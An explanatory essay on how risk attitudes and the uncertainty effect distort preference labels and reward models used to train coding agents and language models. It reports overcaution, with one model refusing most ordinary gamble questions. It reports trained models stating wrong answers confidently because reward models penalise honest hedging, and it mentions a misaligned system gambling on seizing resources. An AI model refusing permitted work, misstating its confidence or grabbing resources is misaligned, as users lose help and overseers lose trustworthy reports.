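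However, both cards were worth $50, so there was little risk for participants to dislike. In Study 4, 604 participants therefore gave hypothetical prices for Target cards worth $50 or $100. Study 6 repeated the box condition with Amazon cards and 219 people in a university laboratory. One participant in twenty received $100 and had to act on their answer, so overstating or understating a price could cost them money. The table gives the average prices.

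| What people priced | Study 4, box | Study 4, token | Study 6, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 card bought outright | $43.50 | $43.50 | $38.70 |
| $50 card from the box or token | $29.44 | $31.64 | $30.47 |
| $50 or $100 card, equal chances, from the box or token | $25.23 | $37.23 | $39.24 |
| $100 card from the box or token | $51.47 | $65.93 | not asked |
| $100 card bought outright | $86.49 | $86.49 | not asked |

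In the box condition of Study 4, people valued a $50 card $14 less when they had to pay to open a box for it, and only another $4 less when the box might contain a $100 card instead. Mislavsky and Simonsohn suspect that some of that $4 also reflects how odd the transaction was, since drawing an unmarked card is stranger than taking a marked one. With tokens, people valued the risky option almost $6 more than the sure one. Neither difference between the risky and sure options was statistically significant.

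In Study 6, people valued the risky box about $9 more than the box with a sure $50 card, a significant difference. They also valued it slightly more than the $50 card bought outright, so the uncertainty effect in its strict sense did not appear. The unexplained box still clearly lowered the price people put on the sure card, by $8.

### Labels, sellers and ratings

Describing an offer as a gamble can lower what buyers will pay for it, even when it involves no risk. In *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept* (2013), Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein asked people to price either a sure $50 certificate or an even chance of a $50 or $100 one, using six different labels. Buyers offered less for a "lottery ticket", "raffle", "coin flip" or "gamble" than for a "gift certificate" or "voucher", whether the offer was sure or risky. When the sure and risky offers had the same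 label, the uncertainty effect disappeared.

A riskless lottery ticket is odd, so this experiment may also have measured how people react to unexplained features. When Mislavsky and Simonsohn asked 600 people to rate such offers, participants rated a coin flip that pays $50 whether it lands heads or tails as stranger than one that pays $50 or $100.

Yang and colleagues instead favor the explanation that buyers fear a bad deal. Someone who pays $60 and draws the $50 certificate has overpaid, so buyers focus on the worst result. Raising the better prize from $100 to $200 barely changed buyers' offers, from $34 to $37, but raised sellers' asking prices from $50 to $74.

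The label also mattered much less to sellers. For the gamble between $50 and $100, buyers offered $42.64 for a "gift certificate" and $25.60 for a "lottery ticket". People who already owned it asked for $49.68 for the certificate and $50.74 for the ticket. In a follow-up with all six labels, sellers' average prices ranged from $38 for a "gamble" to $50 for a "voucher", but the differences between labels were not significant overall.

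Mislavsky and Simonsohn read this research as showing that the uncertainty effect appears in willingness to pay, the most a buyer will offer, but not in willingness to accept, the least a seller will take. The evidence on willingness to accept is indirect, because sellers in these two experiments priced only gambles, never a sure $50 certificate. Still, their average asking price of about $50 makes a large dislike of the gamble unlikely.

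Ratings are even stronger evidence against a general dislike of gambling. In Moon's first study, 201 students watched trailers for two films. They expected to enjoy an uncertain choice between the films as much as the better one, and significantly more than the worse one. *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty* (Moon and Nelson, 2015) concludes from seven studies that the apparent dislike of risk comes from asking people to name a price.

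Expected enjoyment is also a biased measure of value. An uncertain film can't be as good on average as the better of the two, so the students rated the gamble too highly. Moon and Nelson did not find the effect in a choice task, but Gneezy and colleagues did, as did Ahler and Sood with hypothetical choices. Since most preference labels are choices, developers can't assume that the problem only affects prices.

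### How much of the cost belongs to risk?

Comparing a gamble with its worst result shows whether the uncertainty effect occurs, but it understates how much people dislike risk. The risky box in Study 4 could contain a $100 card, so a buyer who didn't mind risk should have paid more for it than for a box with a guaranteed $50 card.

A better benchmark is the average price of the two sure cards. The $50 and $100 cards averaged $65 when bought outright and $40.46 when bought from a box, so the unexplained box lowered the average by about $24.50. People offered $25.23 for the risky box, about $15 less than the average for the sure boxes. For tokens, the same calculation gives a loss of about $16 from the unexplained feature and $11.50 from the risk. By this measure, risk accounts for roughly 40% of the total loss and the unexplained feature for 60%.

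Study 6 had no sure $100 card, but we can assume, as Mislavsky and Simonsohn do, that people would pay twice as much for one as for the $50 card. On that assumption, the unexplained box lowered what people would pay by about $12, and the risk lowered it by about $6.50, roughly a third of the total reduction. The effect of risk was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). If people value a second $50 of credit less than the first, the true effect of risk was smaller.

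These shares are rough because they are based on averages from different groups and on the assumption that oddity would lower the value of a gamble by as much as it lowers the average value of the sure cards. Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge that they never tested a purchase that was risky but fully explained. If people valued such a purchase as little as the risky box, oddity would not explain the low price of the gamble. Mislavsky and Simonsohn consider this unlikely, and familiar gambles offer some support for their view. For example, Mazar, Shampanier and Ariely found that shoppers preferred a 10% chance of getting an item free to a certain 10% discount.

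The part due to risk may not be a fixed cost of accepting a gamble. The 1992 weighting curve treats a 50% chance as 42%, which would explain only about $2 of the $15 drop in the box condition and $3 of the $11.50 drop with tokens. Fear of a bad deal could explain much of the rest, and that fear would depend on the price and the prizes. The cost of oddity also varies, since the box took $14 off the $50 card but $35 off the $100 card.

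A standard gamble about a script is an odd offer because coding agents don't normally ask users to trade a partial repair for a stated chance of a full one. If 60% of the labeller's gamble cost of 20 came from that oddity, only 8 points would come from risk. Without the oddity, the risky edit would be worth 72 to her and she would choose it over the partial repair, while a standard gamble would record the partial repair at 73 instead of 85. However, the 60% comes from people pricing gift cards, and the share could be quite different for labellers judging code.

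## Do today's labels and reward models penalise uncertainty?

The closest evidence from AI training is about hedging, which means stating that an answer may be wrong. Reward models give hedged answers much lower scores. It is less clear whether human labellers do the same.

### Reward models and hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They presented the same answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model with some skill at the task should score the four possible answers in this order:

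right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The hedge may prompt the reader to check the answer. This makes a right answer slightly less useful, because the check wastes time, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful.

None of the five models scored answers in this order. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one. This accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer carried the hedge, with a range of 9.4 to 30.6 points across models. The smallest fall was in an older model that had little accuracy to lose, since it scored the right answer higher only about half the time even without the hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public leaderboard of reward models, scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one on nearly three quarters of the maths problems.

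The models also preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. The direct version won most comparisons in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In the one exception, a model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. Three of the five models share a training pipeline, so their results are not independent.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. Just before a reward model computes a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that separates hedged answers from direct ones. They removed each answer's component along that direction:

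corrected h = h − (p · h) p

After this correction, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Hedged wrong answers now beat direct wrong ones more than half the time in 14 of the 20 combinations.

The correction also introduced errors elsewhere in the ranking. On questions that a model got right, the hedged right answer now outscored the direct one between 24% and 45% of the time, although it should never do so. The hedged version won more often on questions that the model got wrong, so the corrected scores still partly reflected when doubt was warranted.

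### Scores for stated confidence

A similar bias appears when an answer gives its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and gave one a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

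Leng and colleagues point out that training data for reward models rarely include such numbers. Labellers therefore probably didn't teach this preference directly, and it may have generalised from a preference for confident wording. A bias in a reward model is weak evidence that the people who labelled its data share it.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first gives the reward model extra training, so that it favours high confidence on answers that won their original comparison and low confidence on answers that lost. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains:

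adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 if the answer scores 1 point above the average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

Both methods narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On grade-school maths problems, the first method reduced that gap by an average of 6.44 points for one language model and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. However, both methods rely on existing labels or scores to decide which answers deserve confidence. If labellers chose a persuasive wrong answer, the methods would encourage the language model to state that answer confidently.

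Completely removing the preference for confidence can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues checked whether their reward models favoured a statement of "high" confidence more often on questions the models got right. Complete removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

### What human preference data show

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of the bias against uncertainty in older training data. They counted expressions of uncertainty and certainty in four preference datasets, including two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that claimed certainty.

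Labellers did not favour claims of certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts, and plain texts won a little more often than texts containing them. The data therefore suggest that labellers mildly dislike expressed doubt rather than like expressed confidence.

Even the mild dislike of hedging is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues did not hold correctness fixed, and hedged answers may be wrong more often. When the same researchers asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. A labeller who rejected hedged answers from these models would often have been right to do so. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so it may be weak evidence of human judgement.

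The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. It gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 to claims of certainty and −1.86 to hedges. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, plain openings' lead of 5.9 over hedges means they would win more than 99% of comparisons, while the small difference in the preference data corresponds to a lead well under 0.5. The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored the opening words without an answer after them. Still, a reward model may turn a slight tendency in its labels into a large penalty.

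The bias may then reach the finished system. Zhou and colleagues found that the original language models in two families hedged more often than they claimed certainty, while the versions trained with human feedback claimed certainty more often than they hedged. Leng and colleagues found a similar shift towards high confidence scores.

Some developers penalise hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts words such as "perhaps" and "appears", and allows more of them in longer descriptions. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. This is meant to stop a model from escaping criticism by hedging everything. But the rule doesn't check whether the doubt is justified, so it can also penalise a description that is honest about what can't be seen in a blurred image.

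### The gamble that doesn't look like one

It is tempting to describe a penalty on hedging as risk aversion, but a confident answer is often the larger gamble. Suppose a labeller who later learned the truth would assign these values:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 100 | 0 |
| Hedged | 80 | 40 |

If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the plain version has an expected value of 50 and the hedged version 60. The hedged version's results also vary less, so a risk-averse labeller who knew the odds would have two reasons to prefer it. Someone who cared only about expected value would choose the plain version once the chance of being right exceeded two thirds, and a risk-averse person would need a higher chance.

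But the labeller usually doesn't know the odds, and she is reminded of them only when an answer hedges. Suppose she takes 20 points off anything that looks like a gamble, as in the script example. The hedged answer falls from 60 to 40, while the plain answer stays at 50 because nothing marks it as uncertain. She now picks the plain answer, and would do so whenever its chance of being right was above one third.

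She could also make the same choice without disliking gambles, if she assumed that a plain answer is almost certainly right. Zhou and colleagues found evidence that users assume this. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on claims of certainty, but looked up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge.

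Hedges can be valuable to people who respond to them in this way. In a scored version of the game, participants received feedback after each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. Half the system's answers were wrong, so always relying on it would have scored zero overall. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

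Other groups first used a system whose hedges were sometimes misleading. When some right answers in the first 20 rounds were needlessly hedged, people decided correctly 66% of the time in the misleading rounds and 98% of the time once the hedges became accurate. When some wrong answers sounded certain instead, the figures were 76% and 86%. Needless hedging did more harm at first, but the effect of false confidence lasted longer.

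Which way the labeller errs therefore depends on which option looks uncertain. An honest "I don't know" has a nearly certain result, but its wording expresses doubt. If it is worth 45 points and she takes off 20 for the doubt, she ranks it below a confident guess with a 40% chance of being right, and labels like this would encourage guessing.

With the broken script, the same habit encourages timidity. The agent says the risky edit has an 80% chance of success, so the labeller takes off 20 points and chooses the partial repair. If the agent had described the same edit as "a fix for the script", she might have seen no gamble and approved it. Training on both labels would reward the agent for not stating the odds.

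### Language models as labellers

When a language model supplies the preference labels, its attitude to risk can influence the training data. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measured these attitudes in nine models by having them choose between even-odds gambles and a range of sure amounts. One test, which also covered older OpenAI models, used a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, with an expected value of 10. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The benchmark counts 9.49 as risk neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 gets an estimate in that range.

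Older models made choices that went against expected value because they gave more weight to the details of the scenario, not because they were bad at arithmetic. Most of them stated an expected value in at least 93% of those choices, and the figure was rarely wrong. Newer models often ignore the details. GPT-4o never discussed the scenario in 35% of the choices where it followed expected value, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

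This makes the newer models more predictable labellers, but it doesn't guarantee that they measure outcome value well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception among recent models and was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a teachers' pension fund. It calculated that the riskier fund had the higher expected return, but chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them.

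That explanation is about the value of the results, not a dislike of risk. A labeller who only averaged the stated returns would have missed it. However, as acknowledged in the benchmark, a model's explanation may not reflect how the model made the choice.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found near-neutral attitudes in models that reason before answering. Their most detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model. It switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher, weighted probabilities nearly evenly, and showed little loss aversion. Models that answered without reasoning were less consistent.

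However, Qwen3-4B was strongly averse to ambiguity, or unknown odds. Given a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, it usually took the known chance, even though the gambles had matched expected values. This result may matter more for labelling than the model's neutral attitude to stated odds, because few real outputs come with a probability. A model with this aversion might mark down an edit that "may fail" more than one that "fails 20% of the time".

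Neutral choices between stated gambles also don't show that a model will act on its own uncertainty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models could answer hard questions or abstain, and were told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. They almost never abstained, even when a wrong answer lost them 100 times as many points as a right one earned. On one very difficult test, most models would have lost far fewer points if a simple rule had used their stated confidence to decide when to answer.

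### When the wording changes the choice

Some models' risk attitudes depend on whom they are choosing for. The table gives certainty equivalents from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* for gambles with an expected value of 10 tokens. A certainty equivalent of about 9.5 is risk neutral.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
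| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would benefit, and all five were most cautious, or tied for most cautious, when choosing for a person. If Opus 5 discounted the risky edit in the same proportion as in the benchmark, the edit's expected value of 80 would fall to about 73 when the model chose for itself and 64 when it chose for a human. Since the partial repair is worth 65, a prompt that mentions the user could reverse the label. This calculation is only illustrative, because the benchmark tested even odds and a model may discount an 80% chance less.

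Larger stakes also made several models more cautious. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued a gamble at about 5% below its expected value when that value was $10, and about 15% below when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to about 8% below. A developer who checked a labelling model only on small code changes could therefore miss its caution about large ones.

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models under changes that should not matter. Reversing the order of the two options moved its certainty equivalent by almost 1 token out of 10, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by about 1.5. Such changes had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The benchmark's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, which contradicts the benchmark's own figures.

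The researchers left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused 69% of the basic token choices made for a human. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% when the sure option came first. If developers discarded refused comparisons like these, nearly all the remaining labels would come from prompts that put the sure option first.

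Emotional instructions had an even larger effect on Qwen3-4B. Tak and colleagues found that a prompt describing mild fear made it refuse every gamble, whatever the expected value. A prompt describing anger made it accept some gambles that were worth less than the sure amount. Developers are unlikely to use fear prompts for labelling, but they might tell a model to act as a cautious code reviewer, and they should check how that affects its choices.

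These three groups of researchers tested models as decision-makers or answerers, not as labellers comparing two outputs. If labelling models behave the same way, asking one model for more labels will not average out its attitude to risk, because it will tend to repeat its choice. Most of the leading models in the benchmark switched abruptly from always taking the gamble to always taking the sure amount. Such a model might choose the partial repair of the broken script 50 times out of 50. The Bradley-Terry formula would then have no finite best-fitting lead, so the labels would show which edit the model ranked higher but not by how much.

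## Should attitude to risk be removed at all?

Removing a labeller's attitude to risk makes sense only if the value she places on each outcome exists independently of her choices between gambles. Some economists deny that it does. Others accept it but think caution can be reasonable, or that an AI system should share the caution of the person it acts for.

### Utility as whatever choices reveal

Suppose the labeller is indifferent between the partial repair and the risky edit when the chance of a full repair is 81%. On a strict reading of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the utility of the partial repair is 81, because "utility" just means the numbers that reproduce her choices. She may also rate the finished script at 65, but on this reading that is no reason to change the 81.

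Leading theorists took this position. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their numerical utility scale had any normative significance. Savage warned against confusing this kind of utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Arrow called measurable utility under certainty meaningless.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* separated two senses of the term. In the classic sense, utility measures strength of preference, so a person can judge that one improvement is larger than another. In the newer sense, utility is a scale built from a person's choices between some gambles that predicts their choices between others. The two scales need not agree. Dyer and Sarin note in *Relative Risk Aversion* (1981) that Ellsberg and others refused to equate them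 because risk plays no part in judgements of strength of preference.

If the two scales differ, the 81 would mislead a developer deciding, for instance, whether a partial repair is worth ten more minutes of the user's time.

In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, different questions produced conflicting values for the same health state. The strict reading also gives us no basis for choosing between those values. A separate measure of strength of preference would give us one.

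### Strength of preference and the curve on top of it

Dyer and Sarin imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the standard definition, this person is risk averse. But going from no oranges to three may matter as much to them as going from three to eight. The value they place on three oranges is then halfway between the values they place on none and eight, which is also the average value of the gamble. The risk itself makes no difference to them, so Dyer and Sarin call them relatively risk neutral.

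Their method uses two functions. The first, v, measures strength of preference, so that a larger gap in v means a larger improvement. The outcome values of 0, 65 and 100 in the script example are on this kind of scale. The second, u, is the utility that choices between gambles reveal. The two are linked by:

u = f(v)

If f is a straight line, the person chooses by expected outcome value. If f flattens as v rises, the person is relatively risk averse and will give up some expected outcome value to avoid risk.

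Suppose the labeller's curve is f(v) = 10√v, which leaves 0 and 100 where they were. The risky edit's expected utility is still 80, but the partial repair's utility rises:

utility of the partial repair = 10 × √65 ≈ 80.6

She narrowly prefers the partial repair. Her certainty equivalent for the risky edit is 64, because 10 × √64 = 80, so she gives up 16 points of expected value to avoid the risk. Another labeller might have a straight f and rate the partial repair at 80.6. Both would make the same choice and give the same answer to a standard gamble, so only a separate measurement of v could distinguish them.

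The same reasoning applies to quantities, such as the number of failing tests that an edit fixes. For a quantity x, Dyer and Sarin derive:

r(x) = m(x) + v′(x) × r_v

Here r(x) is the standard measure of risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), and m(x), which is −v″(x)/v′(x), measures how quickly further units lose value. r_v is the same kind of measure applied to f, and v′(x) converts it into units of x. The quantity economists usually call risk aversion therefore combines the rate at which further units lose value with an attitude to risk.

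The two parts can cancel out. A labeller who always chose the edit with the higher expected number of fixed tests would look risk neutral. But if each further fixed test mattered less to her, with v = √x, she could choose this way only if f(v) = v², which would make her risk seeking in Dyer and Sarin's terms.

This separation leaves open whether f ought to be straight. The economist John Harsanyi argued that it should be, so that preferences between gambles depend only on how strongly a person prefers the results. Sarin showed that this requires a condition that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's guarantee.

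When several experts each judge one aspect of a decision, Dyer and Sarin recommend collecting only v from them and then applying a single attitude to risk, which the group agrees on or the decision maker supplies. Otherwise the final ranking may mix very different attitudes to risk. Labellers are in much the same position as these experts. They could supply the values 0, 65 and 100, and the user or the developer could supply f. The finished system could then still be cautious, but the user or developer would have chosen that caution.

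The main difficulty is measuring v. Dyer and Sarin think this measurement ultimately rests on introspection, which no observed choice can verify. They also propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a person's f stays the same across different kinds of result as long as the person is acting in the same role. If so, the same f might serve for both code and prose.

### Extra weight on the worst result

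Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person can be cautious even about utility itself. Her theory starts from another way of writing expected utility, which Thoma and Weisberg set out. We take the utility of the worst result, then add each improvement on it, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak passes each of those chances through a risk function r:

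risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The results run from worst to best, and P₂ is the chance of getting the second-worst result or better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance counts as if its chance were 64%. With the outcome values as utilities, the risky edit is worth:

0 + 0.8² × 100 = 64

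This equals the certainty equivalent from the square-root curve. The two accounts agree, at any odds, about every edit that either fully repairs the script or makes it worse, so no standard gamble between those two results could distinguish the accounts.

The two labellers disagree about an edit that guarantees the partial repair (worth 65) and has an even chance of completing it (worth 100). The edit's expected value is 82.5. The labeller with the square-root curve values it at about 82, because the curve is nearly straight between 65 and 100. The labeller who follows Buchak's formula, with r(p) = p², values it at 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74. Both figures are above 65, so both labellers would prefer this edit to the partial repair alone. Someone who subtracted a fixed 20 from every gamble would value it at 62.5 and refuse it, even though it can't turn out worse than the partial repair.

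Buchak's main evidence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, which show the same preference for certainty as the money managers' bets. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, but Buchak's formula allows it. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², the sure $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and the chance of $1 million is worth 0.012.

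Buchak's theory permits caution without requiring it. As Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that anyone who maximises expected utility is rational, and denies only that rationality requires it.

Critics mostly charge Buchak with allowing inconsistency. A review of *Risk and Rationality* links all but one of the objections Buchak answers to this charge. A person who follows Buchak's formula can make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything unexpected. Suppose a draw gives her $1 million outright 89% of the time, and otherwise lets her choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she plans to take the million because that guarantees her $1 million. If she reaches the choice, the million is worth 1 but the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she gambles. A coding agent that makes many decisions in a row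 could face such choices often, and its developers would have to make it commit to plans in advance.

*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) raises another problem. If two options are equally good, a person should be just as happy to let a coin decide between them. With r(p) = p², the labeller finds the risky edit as good as a sure result worth 64, yet she would value a coin toss between them at only 0.81 × 64 + 0.16 × 36, or about 58. The paper nevertheless argues that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences.

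*Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (Pettigrew, 2020) defends the orthodox theory by arguing that it can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory allows. It can do this, for example, by letting the utility of a result depend on the gamble that produced it, so that a broken script is worse if a safe edit was available. But then the developer no longer has a single value for a broken script.

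A curved utility function alone seems unable to explain all ordinary caution. *On Risk and Rationality*, by Armendt, cites Matthew Rabin's theorem that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large. Almost nobody is that cautious, so refusals of small bets need another explanation, which could be a risk function like Buchak's or one of the distortions that experiments have found.

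The inconsistency objections are serious for an agent that acts over many steps, but they don't show that a person who gives extra weight to the possibility of a broken script has misjudged the odds. Developers therefore need a better reason to discard her caution.

### Should a system learn the user's caution?

Some researchers think an AI system should learn a person's attitude to risk along with their other preferences. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* illustrates this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a new restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, and both know they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where she is sure of a table. An assistant that used only these values and odds would send both diners to the new restaurant, which is not what Kate wants.

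Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an agent "risk-aligned" if it acts on its user's attitude to risk. They tested an established learning method in simple grid worlds and found two shortcomings. The comparisons people are asked to make may contain no information about risk, and the algorithm has no explicit way to represent it.

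Most methods that learn from preferences maximise the average reward. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that can instead use objectives based on quantiles, which depend on how the reward is spread. A familiar example is the average over the worst half of cases. For the risky edit, that half consists of the 20% of runs that leave the script worse and another 30% that fully repair it, for an average of 60. The partial repair always gives 65, so an agent with this objective would choose it.

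It is hard to decide whose caution an AI should learn. A labeller loses nothing if the script breaks, so her choice reflects either her own habits or her guess about what a user would want. Kate's assistant should copy Kate's attitude to risk, but labels from hundreds of strangers provide little evidence of it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* therefore distinguishes proxy agents, which should copy their users' attitudes, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers should set or tightly limit.

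Developers may also want a system to have an attitude that no labeller or user has. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models to be cautious about resources under their own control. The aim is safety, since a badly aligned but cautious system might accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on seizing more. They wrote a description of the desired character, including this utility function for x dollars:

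u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. The training made the models substantially more cautious about money. In Google's two Gemma models, this caution carried over strongly to computing time, but more weakly to saving lives and to money for a user. One of the two became too cautious on every test item that called for taking a favourable gamble close to the point of indifference.

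These results suggest that developers can change a system's attitude to risk directly, without relying on the attitude in the labels, but changing it by the right amount is harder.

### The argument from many cases

A developer decides how the agent will treat thousands of scripts, whereas a labeller judges only one. The risky edit's result has a standard deviation of 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points. Over 10,000 independent uses, its average result has a standard error of 40/√10,000, or 0.4 points. That average will almost certainly fall between 79 and 81, well above the cautious edit's average of 65. A developer who cares about the average therefore has little reason to avoid the risky edit.

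Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, makes this argument with higher stakes. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks many people would save the one, even with time to reflect, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer must settle 100 such choices at once, the safe rule saves 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma considers the safe rule unreasonably cautious at that scale.

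In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson called a similar line of reasoning a fallacy. He had offered colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Over 100 bets, the colleague would almost certainly come out ahead, but he could lose as much as $10,000, and the utility of each possible result matters as well as the chance of winning.

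Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse any series of such bets. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, the colleague would rather skip the 100th, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

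The theorem depends on that condition about wealth. Samuelson noted in a footnote that a long series of bets can be worthwhile if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes don't hurt too much. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) notes that Ross and others gave examples of expected-utility maximisers who refuse one gamble but accept enough of them together.

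Samuelson also said his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Splitting a risk into small independent pieces reduces it, but adding more full-sized risks does not. For a developer who cares about the average result, 10,000 scripts are like those small bets. Each script can move the average by at most 0.01 points, and even a sharply curved f is almost straight over so small a range. With the square-root curve, a near-certain average of 80 has a utility of about 89, compared with 80.6 for an average of 65.

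The answer changes if the developer applies the curve to each script separately and then adds up the utilities. The risky edit averages a utility of 80 per script and the cautious edit 80.6, however many scripts there are. A large number of scripts therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself. The developer must first decide whether better scripts for some users can make up for a broken script for another.

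### When the average is a poor guide

The calculation for 10,000 scripts assumes that failures are independent. Copies of one coding agent share the same weaknesses, so an update to a popular software library might make the agent's edits fail everywhere at once. If the results of any two uses have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 12.7 points instead of 0.4, and further uses barely reduce it. The expected average is still 80, but an average below 65 becomes a realistic possibility. A developer with any dislike of risk would then have a reason to consider the cautious edit.

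Failures that can't be undone cause a different problem. Suppose a failed edit destroys the project, so the agent can do no more work on it. Over three scripts, the risky edit earns an expected total of 195.2 points and the cautious edit earns 195. Over four, the totals are 236 and 260. Even someone who is neutral about risk should then prefer the cautious edit, because after a failure the user also loses all the later repairs. The value of 0 assigned to a worse script was therefore too high. A labeller who rejects the risky edit for this reason is responding to its consequences, and subtracting her supposed risk aversion would discard that information.

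A single user may also face the gamble only once. If 10,000 people each use the risky edit once, about 2,000 get a worse script, and nobody receives the average of 80. Someone who uses it on ten scripts has about a 12% chance of doing worse overall than with the cautious edit. Over 100 scripts, the chance falls well below 0.1%, so a heavy user has much the same reason to accept the gamble as the developer does.

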